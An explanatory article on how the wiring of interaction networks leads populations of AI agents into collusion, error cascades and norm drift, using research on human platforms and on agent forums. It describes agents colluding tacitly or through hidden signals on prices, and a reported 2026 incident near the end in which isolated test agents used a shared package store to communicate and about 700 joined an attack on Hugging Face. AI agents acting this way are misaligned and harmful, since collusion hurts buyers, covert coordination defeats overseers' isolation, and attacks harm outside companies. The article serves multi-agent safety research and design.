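# How the structure of interaction networks makes populations of AI agents behave badly

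## What an interaction network is and how a population of agents can go wrong

An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps, using tools, a memory or messages. Most agents have so far worked alone for one person or firm, but they increasingly interact with one another in shared codebases, in online shops and on message boards. An interaction network describes which agents can message, observe or trade with which others. A badly chosen network can lead a population of agents to collude, spread errors or adopt bad habits, even when each agent behaves well by itself. Anyone who builds a system where agents interact therefore has to evaluate the network as well as the agents.

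Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department. They found that organisations still rarely connect agents on purpose, except in coding tools that assign sub-tasks to worker agents. But agents also meet without such planning, as when two assistants edit the same document or calendar, or a customer sends their own agent to a company's help desk. Since January 2026 some Australian cardholders have been able to authorise an agent to complete purchases for them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that interactions between agents could outnumber those that involve people before anyone understands how to make interactions between agents go well.

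### Six agents, wired three ways

A link is a connection between two agents, and an agent's degree is the number of links it has. We can draw six agents, A to F, as dots on paper.

In a star, A sits in the middle, and the only lines join it to the other five agents. A has degree 5 and the others have degree 1. A is a hub, meaning an agent whose degree is far above the average, which here is about 1.7. In a ring, the six agents sit in a circle and each has a line to its two neighbours, so every degree is 2. In the all-to-all network, every pair has a line. Each agent has degree 5, as A did in the star, but none is a hub because the average is now also 5.

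Now suppose B learns something, and every agent that hears it passes it along all its links in the next round.

| | Star | Ring | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links among 6 agents | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| Highest degree among 6 agents | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Rounds until all 6 have B's news | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Links among 10,000 agents | 9,999 | 10,000 | 49,995,000 |
| Rounds until all 10,000 have it | 2 | 5,000 | 1 |

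The wiring affects reliability as well as speed. In the star, everything passes through A, which can garble or withhold it, and if A fails, the other five agents lose all contact with each other. In the ring, news travels slowly but can arrive from two sides, so the last agent to hear it can compare two versions. All-to-all wiring exposes everyone to B's mistake at once, but each recipient has four other agents to check with. A population is well-mixed if every agent can meet every other, as in this last drawing. Real populations seldom are, though many simple models of how things spread assume it.

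Links also differ in kind. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, including a file that one writes and another reads. An observation link lets one agent see another's past actions without exchanging messages. It often runs one way, as when a seller follows a rival's prices without the rival knowing. A shared board is any place where many agents can both read and write, such as a forum or a shared folder, whether or not anyone intended it as one. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents used the filenames in a software store as a shared board.

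A designer can let six agents all reach one another by connecting each to a shared board, which takes six connections instead of the fifteen needed to link them directly. For 10,000 agents, a board takes 10,000 connections instead of nearly 50 million. A diagram of who can message whom would therefore miss most of the network if it left out the boards.

### A market for 10,000 agents

In a hypothetical example, a company opens a message board and market for 10,000 agents, each owned by a different household, repair shop or small trader. The agents buy and sell refurbished electronics, post on the board and send one another private messages. Anyone can see the listings and past sale prices. The company, as operator, writes the rules and runs the software, but it did not build the agents and cannot look inside them. Many of the agents run on the same few models.

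This is close to what Reid and colleagues call federated governance, in which several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules and each controls its own. Federated governance lies between a system where one organisation controls every agent and the open internet, where no central authority sets rules. The market's operator can suspend an account or change what the board displays, but it cannot retrain or rewrite an agent that causes trouble.

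### Collusion, cascades and norm drift

Collusion is agents coordinating to gain an advantage that the rules, or the people who run the agents, did not intend. Suppose five agents sell the same laptop, which costs each owner $200. Each agent watches the other four listings and matches any price cut within a minute, so a cut wins no extra sales. After some weeks, all five have stopped cutting and charge $290, without having sent each other any messages. If an examiner tested one agent alone by showing it the price history and asking for the most profitable price, its answer would be sensible, but buyers lose money when all five agents act on such answers together.

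Reid and colleagues use a similar invented marketplace to illustrate tacit collusion, in which agents converge by watching each other's actions. They distinguish it from explicit collusion, where the agents discuss their plans openly, and from steganographic collusion, where they hide signals in ordinary-looking text, bids or timing. They also observe that collusion usually benefits the organisations whose agents take part. The market's operator therefore cannot count on these organisations to report it.

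A cascade is a spread in which each adoption makes the next more likely. For example, an agent misreads a notice and posts that a courier firm has gone bankrupt. Others repeat the claim, and an agent that arrives later finds it in three places and treats it as well supported, although all three trace back to one misreading. Good results from testing agents individually are weak protection against this. Suppose each agent that reads a false claim rejects it 96% of the time and repeats it 4% of the time. If 50 agents read each post, one false post leads on average to 50 × 0.04 = 2 more. Two become four, and after ten rounds there are about a thousand new posts per round, with growth continuing until few agents are left who have not seen the claim. If only 20 agents read each post, each leads on average to 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 more, and the claim stops spreading after about five posts in all. The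 agents are identical in both cases, so they would score the same on any individual test.

Norm drift is a gradual or sudden change in what a population treats as acceptable, without anyone deciding on it. It changes conventions, which are ways of acting that each agent follows because the others do. On the market, sellers at first write "tested" only after a two-hour diagnostic. A newcomer reads recent listings to learn what the word means, finds tests of between ninety minutes and two hours, and settles on ninety minutes. Later arrivals also copy the shortest test they find. Six months later, "tested" means only that the laptop switches on, but the human owners of the buying agents still assume the word has its ordinary meaning. Comparing one seller's use of the word with that of other sellers would not reveal the drift, because they all use it the same way.

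Drift is harder to correct than a cascade. A false claim about a courier can be traced to its source and corrected. In what Reid and colleagues call shared-understanding drift, the group's vocabulary and customs stop matching the facts even though every agent reasons validly from the information it has. There is no first error or moment of decision, so there is nothing to retract. Reid and colleagues also note that informal patterns become hard to change once enough agents follow them, and can outlast the agents that began them. A cascade can also turn into drift when so many agents repeat a claim that it becomes part of what newcomers learn.

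### How much to blame on the network

Gradient Institute writes in *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks*, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." Anderson similarly argues that a group may lack safety properties that all its members have, such as being easy for people to monitor or correct. Huang, Truong and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, apply this point to agents that share a finite resource, and conclude that safety depends on designing the institutions around the agents as well as the models.

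These are arguments that group failure is possible, and they don't establish how often it happens or how much of it comes from the network's structure. The reliability of individual agents still matters a good deal. Reid and colleagues point out that many group failures begin with one agent's error, so more reliable agents mean fewer cascades. For example, if each agent repeated a false claim 1% of the time instead of 4%, a post with 50 readers would lead to only half a new post on average, and the claim would fade. The market's operator can't control that percentage, but it can control how many agents read each post.

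Anthropic notes that agents with the same underlying model and similar instructions tend to act alike, so when one makes a bad decision, many others probably will too. This can happen even when the agents have no links between them. If 6,000 of the market's 10,000 agents run on one model and that model misjudges a certain kind of contract, 6,000 owners have the same problem on the same day, and no change to the message board would have prevented it.

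### Where these failures sit among the known risks

The most widely used classification of these failures comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. It sorts them by whether cooperation is desirable and how far the agents' goals agree. When cooperation is desirable, failure to achieve it is called miscoordination if the agents share a goal and conflict if their goals differ. Collusion is undesirable cooperation, such as between competing sellers.

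Seven risk factors underlie these three failure modes and can cause a failure largely regardless of the agents' goals. The market examples are invented.

| Risk factor | What it means | In the market |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | A seller's agent knows that a battery is failing |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their connections can transform the group's behaviour | Posts go to 50 readers instead of 20, and false claims begin to spread |
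| Selection pressures | Training and users' choices favour some behaviours over others | Owners drop the agents that earn least, and the pushiest remain |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | Buyers all rush to the cheapest seller, its price jumps, and they all rush to the next |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or make promises too rigid to undo | A seller's agent cannot show that it will ship after payment |
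| Emergent agency | The group gains goals or abilities that no member has | Several agents each do one harmless step of a fraud |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents open new ways to attack | One post carries hidden instructions to every agent that reads it |

Collusion is thus itself one of the three failure modes. Cascades fall mainly under network effects, where Hammond and colleagues list the propagation of errors, and partly under destabilising dynamics. Norm drift doesn't fit under any one heading. Its sudden form resembles the phase transitions they describe, in which a gradual change in connections tips a whole network into different behaviour. But they treat norms chiefly as a remedy, a way for agents to coordinate when they cannot talk. Norms can be both a remedy and a source of failure, which makes drift awkward to deal with. The market needs a shared meaning for "tested",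 and the agents' readiness to copy each other provides one but also allows it to change.

They also count homogeneity, the similarity between agents discussed above, as a network effect. A model that thousands of agents depend on is itself a hub in the network, though a map of messages would not show it. They expect networks of AI agents to be faster and more densely connected than human ones, and also larger, because software is easy to copy. A later framework by Bisconti and colleagues, which *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises, gives network structure even more prominence by naming the pattern of interaction as one of three drivers of instability, along with opaque reasoning and diverging goals.

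### Four features of an online community

People have run wikis, forums and social platforms for decades, and those communities differ in ways that carry over to agents.

Reach is how many agents one message or action can get to. On the market a private message has a reach of 1, a post in the laptop sellers' corner perhaps 200, and a notice on the front page 10,000. Amplification is anything that raises reach when other agents react, such as ranking, reposting or visible counts. If the software moves every post with ten replies from the laptop corner to the front page, ten agents can multiply a post's reach by fifty by replying to it, whether they agree with it or object to it.

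Moderation is the power to undo, hide or sanction what an agent does, and the rules for using that power. A site can keep the power with its staff or share it among its members. Speed is a new difficulty with agents. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure among them can spread faster than a person can step in.

Reputation is a record of past conduct, tied to a lasting identity, that others can consult. Without the lasting identity, the record is useless, because an agent with a bad one can return under a new name. Agents currently enter markets with, in Anthropic's words, "no reputation to lose". Giving them reputations through a public sales history would help buyers avoid cheats, but it would also show each seller immediately when a rival had cut its price, which is the information the five laptop sellers needed.

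### The decisions a designer faces

The operator of the market can set all of these features, and the natural place to look first for guidance is the experience of human communities. The decisions that follow have a rough order because the later ones depend on the earlier ones. The operator has to find the links before capping their number, and has to have a design before testing it on the whole population.

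1. Who can reach whom, including through links that nobody planned?
2. How many links may one agent have, and should there be a limit on hubs?
3. What does the software pass on, and what does it rank up?
4. How much do agents see of one another's actions?
5. Who moderates, and who answers for the population as a whole?
6. What identities and reputations do agents carry?
7. How does the operator test the population before opening, and what does it watch afterwards?

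## What wikis, forums and mass social platforms show

Online communities of people mostly take one of three forms. On a wiki such as Wikipedia, many people edit the same page. On a topic forum such as Reddit, people post and reply in groups that are each devoted to one subject, which Reddit calls subreddits. On a mass platform such as Facebook or Twitter (now X), software assembles a separate feed of posts for each person.

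| | Wiki | Topic forum | Mass platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people see | One common page per subject | One common list of posts per topic | A personal feed |
| Who can reach strangers | Anyone whose edit survives | Anyone who posts in the group | Mainly accounts with many followers, and posts that others reshare |
| What ranks content | Nothing, since the latest version stands | Members' votes and the age of the post | Software that predicts what each person will react to |
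| Who can undo it | Any editor; administrators can also lock pages and ban people | The group's volunteer moderators and the site's staff | Mostly the company |
| What a name is worth | Little extra reach, but a record of past edits | A score from past votes, though each post must win its own | A great deal, because followers see the next post too |

Real sites mix these forms. Reddit also has a personal feed, and Facebook has topic groups. Posts also spread differently from site to site, as *Hatemongers ride on echo chambers to escalate hate speech diffusion* (2023) points out. Reddit offers little scope for resharing, while resharing is the main activity on Twitter and on Gab, a similar platform with very little moderation.

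The message board in the 10,000-agent market starts out as a forum organized by topic. Moving posts with many replies to the front page would make it more like a mass platform.

### Who hears from whom on four platforms

An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear from others who already agree with them. Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues looked for echo chambers in more than 100 million posts and reactions from over a million users of Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab (*The echo chamber effect on social media*, 2021).

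The researchers first gave each user a leaning between −1 and +1. On Twitter, Reddit and Gab, this was the average political slant of the news outlets the user linked to. In the Facebook data on vaccines, it came from the user's likes for pro-vaccine or anti-vaccine pages. They then built a network of who interacted with whom and checked whether users' neighbours leaned the same way. Finally, they simulated a rumour starting from each user and recorded the average leaning of the users it reached.

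On Facebook and Twitter, most users had like-minded neighbours, and a simulated rumour mostly reached people who leaned the same way as its source. On Reddit and Gab, the audience's average leaning was about the same whoever started the rumour. Because the topics differed between platforms, Cinelli and colleagues also compared Facebook and Reddit on news alone. Facebook users again split into separate camps, while Reddit users did not.

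They distinguish platforms where users can adjust the feed algorithm, such as Reddit, from those where they cannot. Their data cannot show that this feature causes the difference, partly because a link meant something different on each platform. On Twitter it meant that one user followed another, on Facebook that two users had commented on the same post, and on Reddit that one had replied to the other. People tend to follow accounts they like, but they often reply to object. The same group could therefore look more mixed in a map of replies than in a map of follows.

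The data on users' leanings are also much less complete for some platforms. Cinelli and colleagues could classify 95% of the users in the Twitter data on abortion and all of those in the Facebook data, but only 15% in Reddit's politics group and 13% on Gab. They also acknowledge that a platform with no internal divisions may itself be one large echo chamber. Gab had almost no left-leaning users, so a rumour there could reach few people outside the right.

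*Hatemongers ride on echo chambers to escalate hate speech diffusion* sorted users by how hateful their posts were instead of by their politics, and did find echo chambers on Reddit, as well as on Twitter and Gab. Gab's echo chambers were uniform and mostly hateful, while Reddit's varied widely. An operator who wants to know whether agents are splitting into camps would therefore benefit from checking several kinds of link, such as replies, trades and observation, before concluding that they are not.

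### When opponents have to share a page

A wiki gives people with opposed views a reason to deal with each other. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (*The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, 2017) studied whether this helps or harms article quality, using more than 220,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics from how much text the editor had added to articles about American conservatism and American liberalism. An article's editors counted as polarised if their leanings were widely spread, as when they included both committed liberals and committed conservatives. A program graded each article on Wikipedia's six-level quality scale.

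More polarised teams produced better articles, even after Shi and colleagues adjusted for article length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. A one-unit increase in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for political articles and by about 2 for the other two subjects.

The figure of 19 is for a whole unit of polarisation, and no two teams in the data differ by that much. The supplement to the published version, by Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019), gives a maximum polarisation of 0.82 and a standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, of 0.048. For each standard deviation of polarisation, mixed teams had about 15% better odds of a higher grade on political articles (19^0.048 ≈ 1.15) and about 3% better odds on the other subjects.

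Wikipedia articles have "talk pages", where editors argue over changes, and these suggest how the mixed teams did it. The most polarised third of teams used a vocabulary 23% more varied than that of the least polarised third, but covered a slightly narrower range of subjects. Polarised teams also argued at greater length, made fewer hostile comments and cited Wikipedia's rules more often. Shi and colleagues attribute this partly to Wikipedia having only one version of each article. Someone who wants to change the climate change article has to persuade, or at least outlast, the editors who disagree, whereas on a feed they could post a rival version to their own followers.

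The balance between opposing views seems to matter as well as the difference between them. Editors surveyed by Shi and colleagues described bitter disputes, often ending in bans, when one person took on a like-minded group. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a comparison of the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, likewise treats political division among the editors of Serbian Wikipedia as a strength.

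Randomly assigned opponents might do worse than these teams, because editors choose their articles and those who stay in mixed teams may be unusually patient. The estimate of editors' politics is also rough. The researchers contacted 500 editors and 118 replied, but the check against party allegiance used only 28 of them and found a correlation of 0.35. Most importantly for a designer, the study compared teams within Wikipedia and did not compare a common page with a feed. The idea that the common page makes opponents cooperate is plausible, but the study did not test it.

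The market could try this idea on the word "tested", whose meaning has been drifting, by keeping a single page that defines it and that agents for both buyers and sellers can edit. Each change would then be visible, and buyers would have a specific definition to object to. This relies on the agents disagreeing. If most of them run on the same model, they may share the same views even if they have different owners.

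### What stays the same across eight platforms

Some features of online conversation barely depend on the platform. *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 500 million comments spanning 34 years. The comments came from Facebook, Gab, Reddit, Telegram, Twitter, YouTube, Usenet (a system of discussion groups older than the web) and Voat (a largely unmoderated site modelled on Reddit). The study measured toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, with Google's Perspective software, which scores each comment from 0 to 1. It counted comments scoring above 0.6 as toxic.

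In almost every dataset, longer conversations contained a larger share of toxic comments. Yet conversations did not become more toxic as they went on, and people dropped out of toxic and non-toxic ones at similar rates. This suggests that whatever makes a conversation long may also make it toxic, rather than the length itself causing the toxicity. Political disagreement could be one such cause, since on Facebook, Twitter and Gab it rose with conversation length, as toxicity did. Avalle and colleagues conclude that human behaviour plays a central part in these patterns, because the patterns persist across platforms with very different software and moderation.

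The amount of toxicity, by contrast, varied a great deal. In news discussions, 2% of comments were toxic on Telegram, between 6% and 9% on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube, Reddit and Usenet, and 19% on Voat. Within Reddit, 1% of comments were toxic in the science group and 9% in the news group, although both groups use the same software. Weak moderation doesn't fully explain the differences either, because Usenet, which Avalle and colleagues class as unmoderated like Voat, had a share of toxic comments close to that of the moderated platforms.

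Deletions may explain part of the variation. *Hatemongers ride on echo chambers to escalate hate speech diffusion* notes that Twitter often removed accounts' most hateful tweets before researchers could collect them. Low toxicity in such data can mean either that people behaved better or that the platform had already deleted their toxic posts.

Avalle and colleagues' results need not contradict those of Cinelli and colleagues, who found large differences between platforms. Cinelli and colleagues measured which people encounter each other, while Avalle and colleagues measured how people talk once they do. A platform's design can change who encounters whom without changing how they talk.

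A more serious tension is that political disagreement went with more hostility in the conversations Avalle and colleagues studied, but with less on Wikipedia's talk pages. The need to agree on one text might explain this, and so might Wikipedia's rules, which editors can appeal to when argument fails. People who choose to write an encyclopaedia may also be better at disagreeing civilly.

### Why the platforms are hard to compare

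That last possibility is a confound, a difference between two groups other than the one under study that could explain the result. Comparisons between whole platforms have many confounds.

People come to the platforms for different purposes. A Wikipedia editor wants a finished article, while someone on Twitter may want to win an argument or gain followers. The platforms also differ in whom they admit. *Inside the Right-Leaning Echo Chambers* (Lima, Reis and colleagues, 2018) found that Gab hosted users whom other networks had banned, some of them possibly for hate speech. Gab is therefore hostile partly because other networks removed these users, and Twitter would have looked more hostile if they had stayed.

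People sort themselves even where anyone can join. Someone who joins a subreddit has chosen its subject and usually knows its tone, so a forum can be full of like-minded people without any ranking software. A larger community can also sustain longer conversations, which tend to be more toxic. Avalle and colleagues' Facebook news data included comments from 60 million people, while their Telegram politics data included comments from about 6,000.

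Business models also make platforms hard to compare, because they vary along with design. A company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, so it has a reason to rank posts by the reactions they attract. Wikipedia is funded by donations and has no such reason. Comparing the two can't separate the effects of ranking from the other effects of the business model.

Following the same people between communities removes some of these confounds. *Investigating toxicity changes of cross-community redditors from 2 billion posts and comments* tracked Reddit users this way and found many switches between toxic and non-toxic contributions by the same user. This suggests that toxicity does not come only from people who are rude everywhere. The switches do not show that a community causes the change, because people choose where to post and may go to certain groups when they are already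 angry. Prolific users also have more chances to switch.

Human platforms can show a designer what is possible. For example, strangers with opposed politics can write good articles together on a very large scale. They can also show which patterns are hard to change. If a pattern appears on Usenet in 1995 and YouTube in 2020, a small change to the interface is unlikely to remove it. But human platforms don't let the operator of the market estimate how much worse things would get if it replaced a common page with personal feeds.

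Answering that would require testing both designs on the same population. This is nearly impossible with people, who remember the first trial and may refuse the second. An operator with copies of the AI agents could start both designs with identical populations.

### Simulated people on a minimal platform

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, did something close to this with 500 simulated users. Each was a language model with a profile based on a real respondent to an American election survey, including age, religion, interests and party. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news story, repost someone else's post or follow another user. Larooij and Törnberg ran the main version five times with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Two other models gave the same general patterns.

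Three familiar problems appeared. The first was separation by party. On average, only about 8% of follow links between users crossed party lines.

Attention was also very unequal. The top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of reposts. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (all users have the same amount) to nearly 1 (one user has everything), was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts.

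Finally, users with more extreme politics had slightly more influence, although the correlation with follower numbers was only 0.11.

Larooij and Törnberg attribute the unequal attention to a feedback loop between reposting and following. When a user reposts something, that user's followers see its author, and some start following them. The author's next post then starts with a larger audience and is more likely to be reposted. Because people and models choose what to repost partly by political sympathy, the loop also builds a network divided by party.

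Their conclusion that these problems arise without a recommendation algorithm is overstated, because their basic platform had a simple one. Each user saw ten posts, five from accounts they followed and five from strangers. The software chose the strangers' posts by how many reposts they had, which amplified posts that were already popular.

The better test is the version that showed strangers' posts in chronological order, one of six fixes that Larooij and Törnberg tried.

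| Version of the platform | Followers of the most-followed user | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Basic platform | 203 | |
| Strangers' posts in order of time | 56 | Extreme users gained influence; party separation remained |
| Much-reposted posts shown less | 132 | No clear effect on separation or extremes |
| Posts from political opponents shown more | 188 | Little change |
| Posts that software rated as empathetic or well reasoned shown first | 168 | Links across party lines rose to about 13%, and extreme users lost influence, but attention became slightly more concentrated |
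| Follower and repost counts hidden | 190 | Users followed and reposted somewhat more |
| Profiles hidden when deciding whom to follow | 192 | Little change |

Showing strangers' posts in chronological order reduced the Gini coefficient for followers from 0.83 to 0.51, so much of the inequality came from ranking by popularity, which a designer can remove. The remaining inequality was still well above the coefficient of about 0.2 that would have resulted if users had chosen whom to follow at random. Separation by party persisted after every repair, so it did not depend on the ranking in the same way.

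The party result may not carry over to markets. Larooij and Törnberg gave their users political identities, and models trained on human writing can imitate partisans. Agents in a laptop market have no parties, although they could divide along other lines, such as which model they run on or whether they act for buyers or sellers. The popularity result seems more likely to carry over, because it requires only that agents see popular posts more often and sometimes follow their authors. It is still disputed whether simulated users are a reliable guide to how people or working agents behave.

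### Moltbook, a forum for agents

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, provides evidence from outside the laboratory. It works much like Reddit, with agents posting in topic groups, replying to one another and voting posts up or down. Because the designs are so similar, differences between the two sites should mostly reflect their participants.

For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected nearly 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 active agents from Moltbook's first eight months. Attention was distributed among these posts much as it is among human ones. Most received few comments while a small number received thousands, and a few topic groups attracted most of the posts. New comments slowed as a post aged, at close to the rate earlier research found on Twitter.

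The clearest difference between Moltbook and Reddit was in voting. A post with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook. De Marzo and colleagues tested whether downvotes, contentious subjects, the author's standing or the timing of votes could explain the gap, and none of these did. Only 0.3% of the agents' votes were downvotes.

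If the market's agents vote like those on Moltbook, the operator cannot expect them to vote down the false claim that a courier has gone bankrupt. Nor can the operator treat a long discussion as a sign of approval.

Agents on Moltbook also tended not to hold long exchanges. In discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies was typically three comments deep, regardless of the discussion's size. Most agents replied to the original post instead of to one another.

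Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, found a similar lack of exchange in a network of 17,417 agents and 161,320 links that they collected within a week of the launch. Replies mostly ran in one direction, and the top 10% of agents received nearly half of the incoming links. Their evidence on small groups is harder to interpret because one measure suggests that agents formed tight local clusters, but a count of connections among sets of three agents was lower than chance would produce.

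*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports that they responded strongly to social rewards such as upvotes, adopted the norms of particular groups and enforced them on others, as people do. But they often failed to behave like the characters their profiles described, and showed little emotional give and take. This combination raises concerns about norm drift, because agents that readily adopt a group's norms and seldom discuss them at length have fewer chances to notice that a norm has changed.

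### How far people steered the agents

All of these findings depend on how many of Moltbook's posts the agents wrote on their own initiative. People wrote the agents' instructions, and according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anyone with an API key (the password that lets a program use the site) could post as any registered agent. Several of the most widely shared screenshots, which newspapers had taken as signs of machine consciousness, came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed on the site.

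There were also far fewer independent participants than it seemed. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. Only about 12% of registered accounts ever posted or commented. Roughly half of the comments that De Marzo and colleagues stored were spam, but the spam was concentrated in less than 1% of posts, which they excluded from their analysis.

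They argue that people could not have directed so many interactions one by one. That is reasonable, but an owner can influence the result without writing each comment. Someone with 88 agents can give them all the same instruction once, and the outcome may look like agents spontaneously agreeing. Hou and Ji call Moltbook a "hybrid human–AI system", which seems the safest description.

The broad patterns of attention are probably more reliable than any striking individual post, because they hold over millions of posts and many months. But De Marzo and colleagues analyzed reply chains and timing only for posts with fewer than 100 comments. They left out the larger discussions, which made up only 0.5% of posts but held about 62% of comments and would matter most to a designer worried about cascades.

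### Chirper, a feed for agents

Chirper resembles Twitter, and its agents had less human steering than Moltbook's. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a person wrote a short description of an agent, and the platform then ran it without further help. The agents chose when to post, whom to follow and what to like. The drawback is that Chirper's models were far less capable than the ones that agents use today. It ran on ChatGPT in mid-2023, according to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), and later on a mix of models.

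*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) examined 32,000 Chirper agents and 7 million English posts from April 2023 to May 2024. Like people, the agents preferred others similar to themselves. They were nearly twice as likely to follow an agent whose posts resembled their own, and this preference was already present when they began following that agent.

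Hashemi and Macy also compared the agents with human networks that other researchers had measured. In the table, a sorting score of 0 means that a trait has no effect on who links to whom, and 1 means that agents or people link only to others who share the trait.

| Measure | Chirper agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Follow links that are mutual | 43% | Similar |
| Sorting by whether a user has posted anything toxic | 0.06 | 0.13–0.15 |
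| Sorting by politics | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Political polarisation (higher means more polarised) | 0.78 | 0.33–0.42 |

The agents were thus more polarised than people but less sorted into separate camps. Hashemi and Macy included only agents with a clear political leaning in this comparison, which probably raised the polarisation score. Liberal agents also outnumbered conservative ones by more than five to one. The weaker sorting is the more convincing of the two differences because it appears for toxicity as well as politics. It would help a designer who wants agents to meet others unlike themselves more often, but it would also leave fewer barriers to toxic behaviour.

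The mutual follow links contrast with the one-sided replies on Moltbook. Following back takes a single action, while a reply requires an agent to return to a conversation and read it. The platforms, models and years also differ, so it is too early to say whether agents in general reciprocate.

The similarity between agents that followed each other increased about sixfold over a year, and it rose similarly among agents that had started with no description. This fits the idea that agents learn from their neighbours, which is how the meaning of "tested" drifted in the market. But the same rise could occur if every agent on the platform was moving towards one style, whether or not the agents were linked. There is some sign of this, since software for detecting AI-written text recognised Chirper posts more easily over time. Hashemi and Macy call their study descriptive, not causal.

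They also measured how much an agent's neighbours help to predict its opinions. Using only the description a person had originally written for the agent, their software predicted whether the agent leaned liberal or conservative with an accuracy score of 64 out of 100. Adding the posts and opinions of its neighbours raised the score to 69. For attitudes towards humans, a frequent and often hostile subject on Chirper, the score rose from 80 to 83. Neighbours therefore added some information, but most of the accuracy came from the original description.

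Instructions can also change agents' behaviour without changing the network. Hashemi and Macy asked 500 agents with a history of toxic posts whether they would share one of those posts again. Half first had to consider the harm it might do, and they were 43% less willing to share it than the rest. The agents only stated what they would do, so their later posts might not have improved as much. The market's operator does not write the agents' instructions, but it could show a similar reminder whenever an agent is about to post.

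## Mapping who can reach whom, including links nobody planned

Researchers could draw the networks of Moltbook and Chirper because the platforms recorded replies and follows. Such records leave out shared boards and shared models, so a fuller map has three layers:

1. Planned links are the channels that the designer built, such as private messages.
2. Unplanned boards are shared boards that nobody meant agents to use for communication.
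3. Common causes are things that agents share, above all an underlying model, that make them act alike without any link.

The designer can copy the planned links from the specification and find most unplanned boards by checking what each agent is permitted to change and see. Common causes are harder to find because they often lie with the agents' owners or the companies that supply the models.

### Planned links

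For each channel, the operator should record who can write to it, who can read it and how many agents one message can reach. Links that only let agents observe each other are easy to leave out, but in Anthropic's pricing experiment a public price list was enough for sellers to match one another's prices.

Agents can also reach each other through chains of links. Suppose the operator stops two rival sellers from messaging each other, but both can still message the same wholesaler's agent. Anything one seller tells the wholesaler can reach the other in two steps. To confirm that two agents are separate, the operator has to check that no chain leads from one to the other.

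The map should also record who can change each link. Reid and colleagues ask who can act on each risk, and find that an organisation loses control as its agents deal with more outsiders. The market's operator can close a message channel that it runs, but if two owners let their agents email each other, only the owners can stop the emails, and the operator may never learn of them.

### Unplanned boards

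To find unplanned boards, the operator can list everything an agent can change and note which other agents can see the change. The list will include shared folders, but also less obvious places such as user names, calendars and caches, which store recently used files.

Agents may use a shared store even when nobody tells them that other agents have access to it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), four agents each had a short arithmetic task and access to the same store for saving notes. Their instructions described the store as part of the agent's own workspace and did not mention other agents.

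Two of the four tasks depended on each other. In one run, the first agent had to add up the digits of 861298 (34), and the second had to add up the digits of 659838 (39). Both had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, although each had only its own number. Each agent saved its sum in the shared store, checked the store again, found an entry it had not written and used it.

The researchers then gave each agent a private store that looked identical to the shared one. Both agents had reported the right product in 49 of 50 runs with the shared store, but in none of 50 with private stores. A second researcher independently rebuilt the experiment and got 47 successful runs with the shared store and none with private ones.

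Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read one another's entries in all 50 runs of the main study, while agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in none. Most of the difference between models came from whether agents saved anything, because an agent that could see another's entry almost always read it (in 493 of 501 runs across all models).

When GPT-6 Astra agents were told to check the workspace again before submitting, they read one another's entries in all 50 runs. When Abrahamsson and colleagues deleted that instruction, they did so in 1 run of 50. The market's operator never sees such instructions, so it can't conclude that a shared folder is harmless just because agents have ignored it so far.

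The experiment made coordination fairly easy because the task text gave both agents the same labels for the two sums, and a useful entry was simple to recognise. It also did not measure whether any agent intended to communicate. But information passed between agents either way, so a map of who can reach whom has to include that link.

### The board in the Hugging Face incident

In a much larger case, in July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, so a map of planned links would have shown none. But the agents all had access to the same store of software packages, and some discovered they could leave text there for others to read.

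*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on an investigation at OpenAI's offices by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It reports that about 1,200 agents used the main board and sent over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, over 90% quickly joined the attack.

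With 1,200 agents on one board, 719,400 pairs of agents could exchange messages, although the plan had allowed none to do so. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

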